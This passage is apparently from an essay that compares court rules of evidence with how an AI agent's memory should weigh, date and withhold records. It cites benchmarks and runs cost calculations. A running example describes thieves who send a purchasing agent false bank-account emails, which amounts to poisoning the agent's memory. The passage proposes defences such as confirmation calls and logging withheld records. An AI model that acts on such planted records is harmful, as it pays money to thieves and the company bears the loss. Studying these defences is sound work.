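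A company could therefore withhold old disciplinary records from an agent that investigates losses, but let it learn freely from the performance of suppliers, tools and its own methods. This would drop most of Rule 404 and keep it only where the reason for it still applies.

### One past event or a changing world

A court decides what happened on a particular occasion and then closes the case. Some of its rules help keep the case closed. On one theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hearsay rule makes verdicts more stable, because an absent speaker whose statement was admitted might turn up after the trial and deny having made it.

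An agent should consider such a denial, even months later. It can treat a record as true for one task and reject it in the next, so it doesn't need to protect its earlier conclusions. But a court's mistake about a letter usually affects one case, while a false record can affect every task in which the agent retrieves it.

Courts and AI agents also treat age differently. Under Rule 901(b)(8), a party can authenticate a document or stored data by showing that it is at least 20 years old, was where it would likely be if authentic, and is in a condition that raises no suspicion about its authenticity. Rule 803(16) then makes an exception to the hearsay rule for statements in an authenticated document prepared before January 1, 1998.

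Courts favour such documents for two main reasons. After so long, the witnesses may be dead or unable to remember. The document was also probably written before the dispute, when its writer had no reason to shape it for the lawsuit. A 2017 amendment gave Rule 803(16) its fixed date. The exception used to cover any document at least 20 years old, and rulemakers worried that it would soon admit huge quantities of unreliable emails and web pages.

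Retrieval systems often do the opposite and favour recent records. The recency term in *Generative Agents*, for example, lowers a record's score the longer it goes unused, regardless of what it describes.

The two approaches answer different questions. Age doesn't make an account of a past event less accurate, but it does make a description of the present less likely to be current. If the chance that a fact changes in each period is r, and changes in different periods are independent, the chance that it has not changed after t periods is

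(1 − r)ᵗ

These examples use invented rates.

| Record | Chance of change | Chance that it is unchanged after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The company sent a payment on March 3 | None, because it is a past event | 100% |
| Delmar's bank account number | 3% a year | 97% |
| The price on a quotation | 5% a month | 54% |
| The number of valves in stock | 20% a day | Practically zero |

If every record decayed at the same rate, an agent would stop trusting the payment record too soon or keep trusting the stock level for too long. A developer should set the rate by type of fact and measure the decay from when someone last confirmed the fact.

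An old record can also be both more trustworthy and less current. Delmar's previous account number was in memory years before the email about a new account arrived, so the email can't have influenced it. Courts give the same reason for trusting old documents. But Delmar may really have changed banks. A system that combines these two effects of age in one score will hide the conflict that should prompt the agent to call Delmar.

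Memory systems often fail to find the current version of a fact. One part of MemoryAgentBench, a set of memory tests, contains facts that later facts replace. Each fact has a serial number, and the instructions state that facts with larger numbers are newer. Even so, the best memory system in the published comparison correctly answered only 54% of questions that needed a single fact. None of the 22 systems correctly answered more than 7% of questions that needed several facts.

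In 2026, researchers improved on this by having a language model list the facts that matched the question and a separate stage select the newest. With histories of 262,000 tokens, this method correctly answered 93% of single-fact questions using GPT-4o and 82% using GPT-4o-mini. On questions that required several facts, the figures were 41% and 27%, respectively.

Most of the improvement came from separating the search for matching facts from the final answer. Changing only how the system made the final choice added two percentage points on average. The method had no significant advantage on 45 questions from LongMemEval, so it may help mainly with questions about current values when every fact carries a version number. Both models are old, and newer ones may need less help.

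The law's preference for old documents therefore has to be adapted for an agent's memory. A record's age can help show that it is genuine, especially if it is older than any suspected attack, but not that an address, price or account number in it is still correct.

### Whether exclusion is worth its cost

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, thought that courts excluded far too much evidence. He believed the purpose of a trial was to apply the law to true facts, so a rule that kept out relevant evidence worked against justice. Eunseol Lee (2025), in *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding*, recounts that Bentham compared such rules to the head start that hunters give a fox. Bentham would have excluded relevant evidence only if it was superfluous or if producing it would cause too much delay, expense or trouble.

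Critics reply that Bentham gave too little weight to fair procedure and trusted officials too much. An agent's developer can use that reply only where fairness matters. If the goal is to pay the right supplier, Bentham's objection still applies, because any true record the system withholds might be the one the agent needs.

#### Free proof in civil-law countries

Courts in continental Europe have long had fewer rules excluding evidence. Medieval courts there had a different kind of rule, which fixed how much each type of evidence counted. According to Lee, the testimony of two eyewitnesses of unimpeachable character was conclusive, and so was a confession, even one obtained under torture. Damaška, in *Evaluation of Evidence*, traces the challenge to these rules to the French Revolution, which promoted the idea that whoever decides the facts should be free to judge the value of evidence. Under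 the modern principle of free proof, judges can consider nearly all relevant, lawfully obtained evidence.

Some agent memory policies store a claim only when two independent sources support it, much like the medieval requirement of two eyewitnesses. They have a similar weakness, because they reject a claim from one excellent source but accept a claim from two poor ones. In experiments by Li and colleagues, such a policy blocked true claims more often than false ones.

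Free proof has problems too. Lee argues that it assumes people left to reason freely will correct their own mistakes, when unregulated reasoning can amplify bias. Giving a model every record and telling it to use good judgment has the same problem. The models in Kwon's tests could weigh the evidence freely, and most treated a casual remark as a settled fact.

A possible compromise is to regulate how much a record counts without excluding it. *Rules of Weight* gives the example of a rule requiring corroboration for certain eyewitness identifications before a court could convict. A memory system could likewise let the agent read an email about a new bank account, but require confirmation before any payment. Unlike a fixed weight in a ranking score, this requirement depends on what the agent is about to do.

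#### Bringing better evidence

Another defence of exclusion is that it changes what people do before the trial. Nance (1988) argues in *Best Evidence Principle* that evidence law contains a general principle that parties should present the best evidence reasonably available. A lawyer who knows that the judge will exclude a secondhand account has to find the eyewitness. The court then gets better evidence and may lose little by excluding the account.

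An agent's memory contains nobody who would respond this way. If a filter removes record C, the removal doesn't prompt anyone to look for the manager's written approval. The agent may not know that anything is missing, and may conclude that Delmar has no approval.

A developer can restore the incentive by having the filter send the agent a notice when it withholds record C, saying that a secondhand note about the approval exists and linking to the original. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that judges who sit without juries don't need a rule of exclusion to make lawyers bring direct evidence, because they can demand it. Software can similarly request the original whenever an action depends on a summary.

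People outside the system still respond to its rules. If the manufacturer never changes a supplier's account based on an email alone, honest suppliers will learn to arrange a telephone call in advance, which a thief will find harder to do. Suppliers must know the rule for this to work, so the company should publish it.

#### Rules for a decider who is not a jury

Dufraimont writes in *Evidence Law and the Jury* that the standard explanation for rules of evidence is that judges use them to control jurors, who have no training in weighing evidence. On that view, a judge sitting alone might not need the rules, and a capable model might not either.

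Frederick Schauer, a law professor, disagreed, arguing that judges share many of the jury's mental weaknesses and may overestimate their ability to overcome them. The experiments with settlement demands support his view. But *On the Supposed Expertise of Judges in Evaluating Evidence* notes that researchers have rarely compared judges with jurors directly.

Schauer's *In Defense of Rule-Based Evidence Law* disputes the view that it is always a mistake to judge evidence by category. A rule that excludes a whole class of evidence will sometimes exclude a reliable statement. But if people often misjudge which statements are reliable, following the rule every time may lead to fewer mistakes than letting them decide case by case.

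Suppose the purchasing agent receives 1,000 emails about new bank accounts, and 20 come from thieves. If a model examines each email and catches 90% of the thieves, the company pays the other two $18,400 each and loses $36,800. A rule requiring a $10 phone call for every change would cost $10,000 and, if the calls catch every thief, prevent the whole loss. The rule is better even though 980 of the calls are about genuine emails.

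If only two of the 1,000 emails came from thieves, the model would miss 0.2 of them on average, at an expected cost of $3,680. Judging each email would then be cheaper than calling about all of them. The case for a general rule therefore depends on how common false records are, how well the model detects them and how much a check costs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schauer's argument lacks strong empirical support, because nobody knows how courts would perform without the rules. A developer can run the same tasks many times with and without a rule and count the errors, which a court can't do with its cases. An agent's rules therefore don't have to rest on a guess about their long-term effects, but the test tasks have to resemble the agent's real work, particularly in the share of false records.

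#### A wrong exclusion in court and in memory

A court that wrongly excludes evidence can send an innocent person to prison, and higher courts seldom correct such mistakes. A study cited by Wistrich and colleagues found only 30 verdicts reversed for errors about evidence in 1990, when federal trial courts held about 20,000 trials a year. Judges had wrongly admitted evidence in 16 of those cases and wrongly excluded it in 14.

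An agent's mistakes are often easier to correct than a court's. If an agent withholds a genuine account number, a clerk can confirm the number that afternoon and the payment will be a little late. A strict rule therefore does less harm when an agent applies it than when a court does, as long as someone can check the record and the system has kept it, since a deleted record would be lost permanently.

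A memory system can wrongly exclude a record without anyone noticing. In court, when a judge excludes evidence, the lawyer who offered it knows about the ruling and can object. An agent that never receives a customer's allergy record has no sign that it should ask about allergies, and the customer doesn't know that the system withheld the record. This could do much more harm than showing the agent an outdated allergy, which might only lead it to avoid a dish unnecessarily.

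A memory system should therefore log what it withholds and why, and someone should regularly check a sample of the withheld records for any that the agent needed. The system should show the agent even doubtful records if they protect someone's safety, with the doubt clearly marked, because the agent can ask the customer about an allergy only if it knows there may be one.
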